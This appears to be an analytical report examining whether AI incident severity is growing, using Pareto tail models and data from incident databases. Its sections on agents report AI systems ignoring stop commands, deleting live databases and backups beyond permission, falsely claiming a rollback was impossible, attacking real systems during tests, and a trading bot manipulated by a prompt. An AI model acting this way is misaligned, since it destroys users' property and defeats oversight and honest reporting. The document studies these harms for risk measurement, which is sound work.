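Doubling the number of incidents doubles the number of large ones but leaves their share at 0.1%. That share roughly triples if every harm doubles in size, or if the tail exponent α falls to 1.25. These two changes have almost the same effect on the share of harms above 100, but harms above 10,000 are about three and a half times as common with the lower α as with doubled harms.

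An analyst needs a complete count of incidents above a fixed size in both periods being compared to show that large incidents have become more numerous. Showing that they make up a larger share of all incidents also requires an equally complete count of the smaller ones. Showing that the tail has become heavier requires the actual sizes of the large incidents, because a heavier tail means that incidents become rare more slowly as size increases above the threshold.

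The share can also rise when nothing has got worse. Suppose better safeguards prevented half of the starting year's incidents below 100 and none of the larger ones. The same ten large incidents would then make up 0.2% of the total, double their original share, even though safety had improved.

### Why new records are expected

Since the largest harm on record tends to grow with the number of incidents, a new record need not mean that incidents are getting worse. The tail exponent determines how fast the record grows. In a Pareto distribution with a smallest harm of 1, the expected number of incidents above size x is n × x^(−α), where n is the total number of incidents. The typical size of the largest one is the x at which this expected number equals 1, which gives

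typical largest harm = n^(1/α)

If harms have a power-law tail with exponent α, ten times as many incidents make the typical largest harm 10^(1/α) times as large. That is a factor of about 4.6 when α = 1.5 and ten when α = 1. With an exponential tail, ten times as many incidents would raise the typical largest harm by only about 2.3 times the average harm.

The size of the largest incident also varies a great deal by chance. Among 1,000 incidents with α = 1.5, the largest has a 90% chance of being between about 48 and 724. The upper figure is 15 times the lower one, so chance can outweigh the effect of a tenfold increase in incidents. Comparing the worst incidents from two different years is therefore a very weak test of whether the tail has changed.

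If all the incidents in a collection come from the same distribution, whatever its shape, each is equally likely to be the largest. Atherton's roundup for August to October 2025 begins with incident 1153, and by mid-November 2026 the front page of the AI Incident Database featured incident 1828. Judging by this numbering, 676 of the 1,828 incidents joined the database in those fifteen and a half months. Even if severity had not changed, there would be a 37% chance that the largest of all the incidents was among those 676.

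### What the counts over time show

The AIID is adding incidents faster. It gained 101 from August to October 2025 and, according to Atherton, 108 in the next three months. Its incident numbering implies another 109 from February to April 2026. It then gained 148 from May to July and about 210 in the three and a half months to mid-November.

*What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that AIID incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 count had passed the 2024 total by October. Atherton told Booth that the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI. These figures count all recorded incidents regardless of size, so they don't show whether large harms are growing.

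The AIM has gained roughly 4,500 incidents and hazards since the spring count. The OECD reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This share adjusts for the growth in coverage, but not for how much people use AI. If incidents doubled while AI news tripled because of product launches and stock-market stories, the share would fall by a third whether people used AI twice as much or ten times as much. The share also gives a small fraud and a mass-casualty event the same weight.

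The MIT tracker is more useful here because it rates severity. According to MIT's *High Severity Multiple Categories*, the number of incidents rated moderate or high in several categories of harm has risen every year since 2012, and almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. MIT's *Number of People Affected* reports that high-severity incidents that exposed more than a million people to risk rose sharply in 2024.

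The near-doubling is faster than the 50% annual growth in all AIID incidents. If both figures are right, the share of incidents with serious harm in several categories rose by up to a third in 2024. This is the best evidence in any of these series that recorded severity has changed as well as the number of incidents, but it is weak. A language model is more likely to find several kinds of harm in an incident with detailed coverage, so more detailed reporting could produce the same rise. The comparison also covers only one year and ends before nearly all of the agent incidents described below, so agents can't explain the rise.

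The count of incidents that expose more than a million people is based on everyone exposed, including people who came to no harm. As products gain users, more of their flaws will pass the threshold, so the count may largely reflect how many people use the same products. That is relevant to how far a single failure could spread, but it isn't a count of large harms.

| Series | Direction | What it holds fixed | What can still distort it |
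|---|---|---|---|
| AIID additions | Rising | Nothing | Press attention, research drives, growth in AI use |
| AIM incidents as a share of AI news | Falling | The amount of AI news | The mix of AI news, growth in AI use |
| MIT count of incidents with moderate or high ratings in several categories | Rising every year since 2012 | A minimum severity rating | Depth of coverage, rating errors, growth in AI use |
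| MIT count of high-severity incidents exposing over 1 million people | Sharp rise in 2024 | A minimum number of people | Size of user bases, press attention |

The mix of harms has changed too. Booth reports that incidents involving malicious actors have increased eightfold since 2022, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025. MIT finds that fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up a growing share of incidents each year from 2021 to 2025. If fraud losses have a heavier tail than other harms, the tail for all incidents will become heavier as fraud's share grows, even if no type of harm becomes more severe. It isn't possible to tell from a trend in the combined data whether the mix of harms has changed or the severity within each type has.

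### What the databases record about agents

Atherton put 11 of the 148 incidents added from May to July 2026 in a group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. The group is broad. It includes three incidents in which criminals used AI to attack others or build phishing sites, and two that took place during tests of AI models. Only one title mentions a sum of money. In that case, a user on X reportedly sent a prompt in Morse code that led a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok to transfer $200,000 in tokens. In another incident, an agent built with OpenClaw reportedly tried to delete the emails of Meta AI researcher Summer Yue despite commands to stop.

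Recorded agent incidents have increased since then. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page lists at least 49 incidents, of which 31 have ID numbers above 1618 and so were added after the May to July batch. These 31 are about 14% of all incidents added since that batch. Some of the increase may come from editors looking harder for agent incidents or applying the label to more of them.

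The table gives some of the cases in which an agent or another AI tool was reportedly involved in harm outside a test.

| Incident | Recorded size | What reportedly happened |
|---|---|---|
| Binance theft, 2026 | $6.34 billion before recoveries | Hackers misused an internal AI tool |
| Grok-linked trading bot, 2026 | $200,000 | A user's prompt triggered a token transfer |
| OpenAI's Operator | $31.43 | The agent made a payment without permission |
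| Espionage campaign using Claude Code, 2025 | About 30 targets | AI carried out 80–90% of the intrusions |
| Claude Code software repair | About 48,000 files | The agent deleted live files and their version history |
| PocketOS | One production database | A coding agent deleted it |
| Claude Cowork | 15 years of family photos | The agent deleted a folder while tidying a desktop |

Only three of the 49 titles give an amount of money, and the largest amount is about 200 million times the smallest. Three values are too few to estimate the exponent, and one case, in which the AI's role is uncertain, accounts for almost all of the total.

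That case is the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. Binance's *Security Incident Update* suggests that the attackers compromised an engineer's laptop, reached an internal service and submitted unauthorised withdrawals. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) adds that they used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and an internal AI tool. But *Binance’s incident report puts developer access in focus* (Makhana Mornings, 2026) points out that Binance's account doesn't establish that an autonomous AI planned or carried out the theft. If the attackers could have reached the wallets without the AI tool, the AIID's rule about harm that would have happened anyway would count against including the theft.

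The size of the loss is also unsettled. Binance and its partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion by 3 November, and recovering all of that money would leave a loss of about $3.5 billion. Binance has promised to cover the losses, and EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports that 98% of the affected token assets had been replenished by the end of October. The final loss may therefore be close to zero for users but billions of dollars for the company.

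Even at its full value, the Binance theft is only weak evidence that large harms are growing. It is about 16 times as large as the North Korean theft of $400 million described earlier. If that was the previous record for a single theft, a Pareto tail with α = 1 gives a one in 16 chance that a new record would be at least 16 times the old one. With α = 0.7, the chance is one in seven. An exponential tail would make such a jump practically impossible. The theft therefore fits a tail that was heavy all along, and one event can't show that the tail has become heavier.

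### Harm during tests

Ten of the 49 agent incidents took place during evaluations, in which developers or outside testers give a model a task to find out what it can do or how it behaves. Testers normally confine the model to an artificial environment, but in these cases it reportedly did something outside the task's limits. These incidents are hard to classify because some of the damage was real even though it happened during a test.

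Three cases come from cybersecurity evaluations that Anthropic ran with the security firm Irregular. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real company whose web domain matched a fictional target's, then took credentials and opened a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 internet targets and broke into one company's application. Other entries describe similar events at OpenAI, Google and Meta. In late October 2026, agents that the firm Trajectory Labs was testing tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation.

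A company whose credentials are stolen during a test is still harmed, so these incidents belong in a list of harms. But an estimate of how often ordinary use goes wrong should exclude them, because the testers had told the models to attack something, often with stronger tools and fewer restrictions than a customer would have. A rise in such incidents could mean only that companies are testing more, or disclosing more of what they find.

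The number of known cases also depends on what counts as an incident. In *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, Marcus (2026) relays an Axios report of at least tens of thousands of agent incidents at AI companies, most of them not known to have caused real-world harm. Adding these to the 49 in the AIID would sharply lower the share of severe incidents, even though the actual harm would be the same. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, a security company that sells protection against such failures, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. That definition would exclude both the Binance theft and the espionage campaign.

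### How agents could change the tail

The main reasons to expect a heavier tail are that agents have wide permissions, work quickly and run as many copies at once. Speed matters most when damage compounds, as it does when each stolen password gives access to more passwords. Suppose that harm starts at 1 and grows exponentially at rate g, and that someone stops the agent with a constant chance λ per unit of time. An incident lasts longer than t with probability e^(−λt), by which time the harm has reached e^(gt). Combining the two gives

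P(X > x) = x^(−λ/g)

The distribution of damage has a Pareto tail with exponent α = λ/g, where λ is the rate at which people or software stop the agent and g is the rate at which the damage grows. If the damage doubles every hour and there is a 50% chance each hour that someone stops the agent, α is 1. If the damage doubles every half hour, α falls to 0.5. If the damage still doubles every hour but better monitoring raises the hourly chance of stopping the agent to 75%, α rises to 2.

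If the damage instead grows at a steady pace, as when an agent deletes the same number of files every minute, the tail is exponential. A faster agent does more damage on average but doesn't produce a heavy tail. This model is simplified, since real attacks don't grow at a constant rate until someone notices, but it is a reason to check the records for how the damage grew over time.

Most recorded deletions look like the steady kind, because the damage was limited to one person's folder or one company's database. The malicious package in the Anthropic test was closer to compounding. On one of the 15 systems, it took credentials that the model then used to enter more of that company's infrastructure. The espionage campaign, which had about 30 targets, also harvested credentials before Anthropic detected and blocked it. These cases show that agents can cause compounding damage, but not how fast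 it usually grows or how often it happens.

Giving agents wider permissions could make losses larger even if the agents don't become less reliable. A company might first give an agent access to a test database and later to its payment system. If a mistake can destroy whatever an agent has access to, the severity distribution will depend on the value of what people entrust to agents. Running many copies of one model adds the risk that they fail at the same time, which can cause very large total harm even when each copy can do little harm.

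There are also good reasons to expect the tail to stay the same or become thinner. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) advises companies to limit agents' autonomy, contain failures and prepare to recover from mistakes. These measures affect the tail differently:

- A spending limit puts a ceiling on each loss, but it has to apply to all of an agent's copies together, or many small losses can still add up to a large one.
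- Recovering a fixed fraction of every loss makes all losses smaller but leaves the exponent unchanged. Recovering half of each loss, for example, reduces a $10 million loss and a $10 billion loss in the same proportion.
- Closer checks on larger actions make the tail thinner. If an action ten times as large is half as likely to get past a reviewer, α rises by about 0.3.

These limits worked in some recorded cases and failed in others. The internal research model stopped its attack after recognising that its target was real, but Claude Opus 4.7 continued across four runs after recognising that its target was probably real. The OpenClaw agent reportedly didn't obey commands to stop.

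Users have also had mixed success in undoing agents' mistakes. In 2025 an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a live database after being told repeatedly not to change anything. According to the AI Incident Database's *agentic ai system* page, it then wrongly claimed that a rollback was impossible, which delayed the recovery. Backups are much less useful if the agent has permission to delete them. In two other cases the agent also deleted what a user would need to undo the mistake. One was the software repair in the table above. In the other, an agent deleted the database of the teaching platform DataTalks.Club along with its snapshots.

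The databases contain many of the safeguards' failures and few of their successes, because journalists rarely have anything to report when a spending limit blocks a bad payment or a user restores a file within a minute. These examples therefore don't show that safeguards usually fail. The databases can show that a particular safeguard can fail, but the proportion of dangerous actions it stops has to come from companies' own logs.

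### What a sound test would need

A convincing test would set a threshold, such as direct losses of $1 million adjusted for inflation, before anyone looks at the results. An analyst who chooses the threshold or the dates after hearing about the Binance theft will probably pick ones that make the latest period look worse. The test should also cover one type of harm at a time and count incidents in evaluations separately from those in ordinary use.

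Reporting above the threshold has to be equally complete in both periods. To allow for late entries, the analyst might wait two or three years before comparing recent losses with older ones.

The test also needs data on exposure, meaning how much the systems are used, because total harm can rise while harm per use falls, as in the estimates of self-harm conversations with chatbots. For agents, a useful measure of exposure might be the number of tasks, grouped by what the agent had permission to do and how much value it could affect.

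Finally, a test needs enough large incidents. The table shows roughly how many give it an 80% chance of detecting a real change at the usual 5% significance level. The first two rows assume equal exposure in both periods, and the last two assume a Pareto tail above the threshold.

| Change | Large incidents in the earlier period | Large incidents in the later period |
|---|---|---|
| Large incidents become twice as frequent | 23 | 46 |
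| Large incidents become 50% more frequent | 78 | 117 |
| α falls from 1.5 to 1 | 95 | 95 |
| α falls from 1.5 to 1.25 | 470 | 470 |

A doubling in the number of large incidents would be detectable long before a moderate change in the exponent α. If α fell from 1.5 to 1.25, harms at least a thousand times the threshold would become more than five times as likely among large incidents, but detecting that change reliably would take about 940 large incidents. In the agent record, three incident titles include a sum of money, and only one of those sums exceeds $1 million.

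A lower threshold would help by adding more losses to the data. If α is 1.5, about 32 times as many losses exceed $100,000 as exceed $1 million. But public reporting of smaller losses is less complete, so most of the additional data would have to come from the companies that build or use agents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* argues that existing reporting processes rely too heavily on public information, which leaves out sensitive records such as an agent's reasoning and browser history. Those records would help investigators determine what the agent contributed to a loss. Measuring a trend would also require the size of each loss and the number of similar tasks that ended without one.
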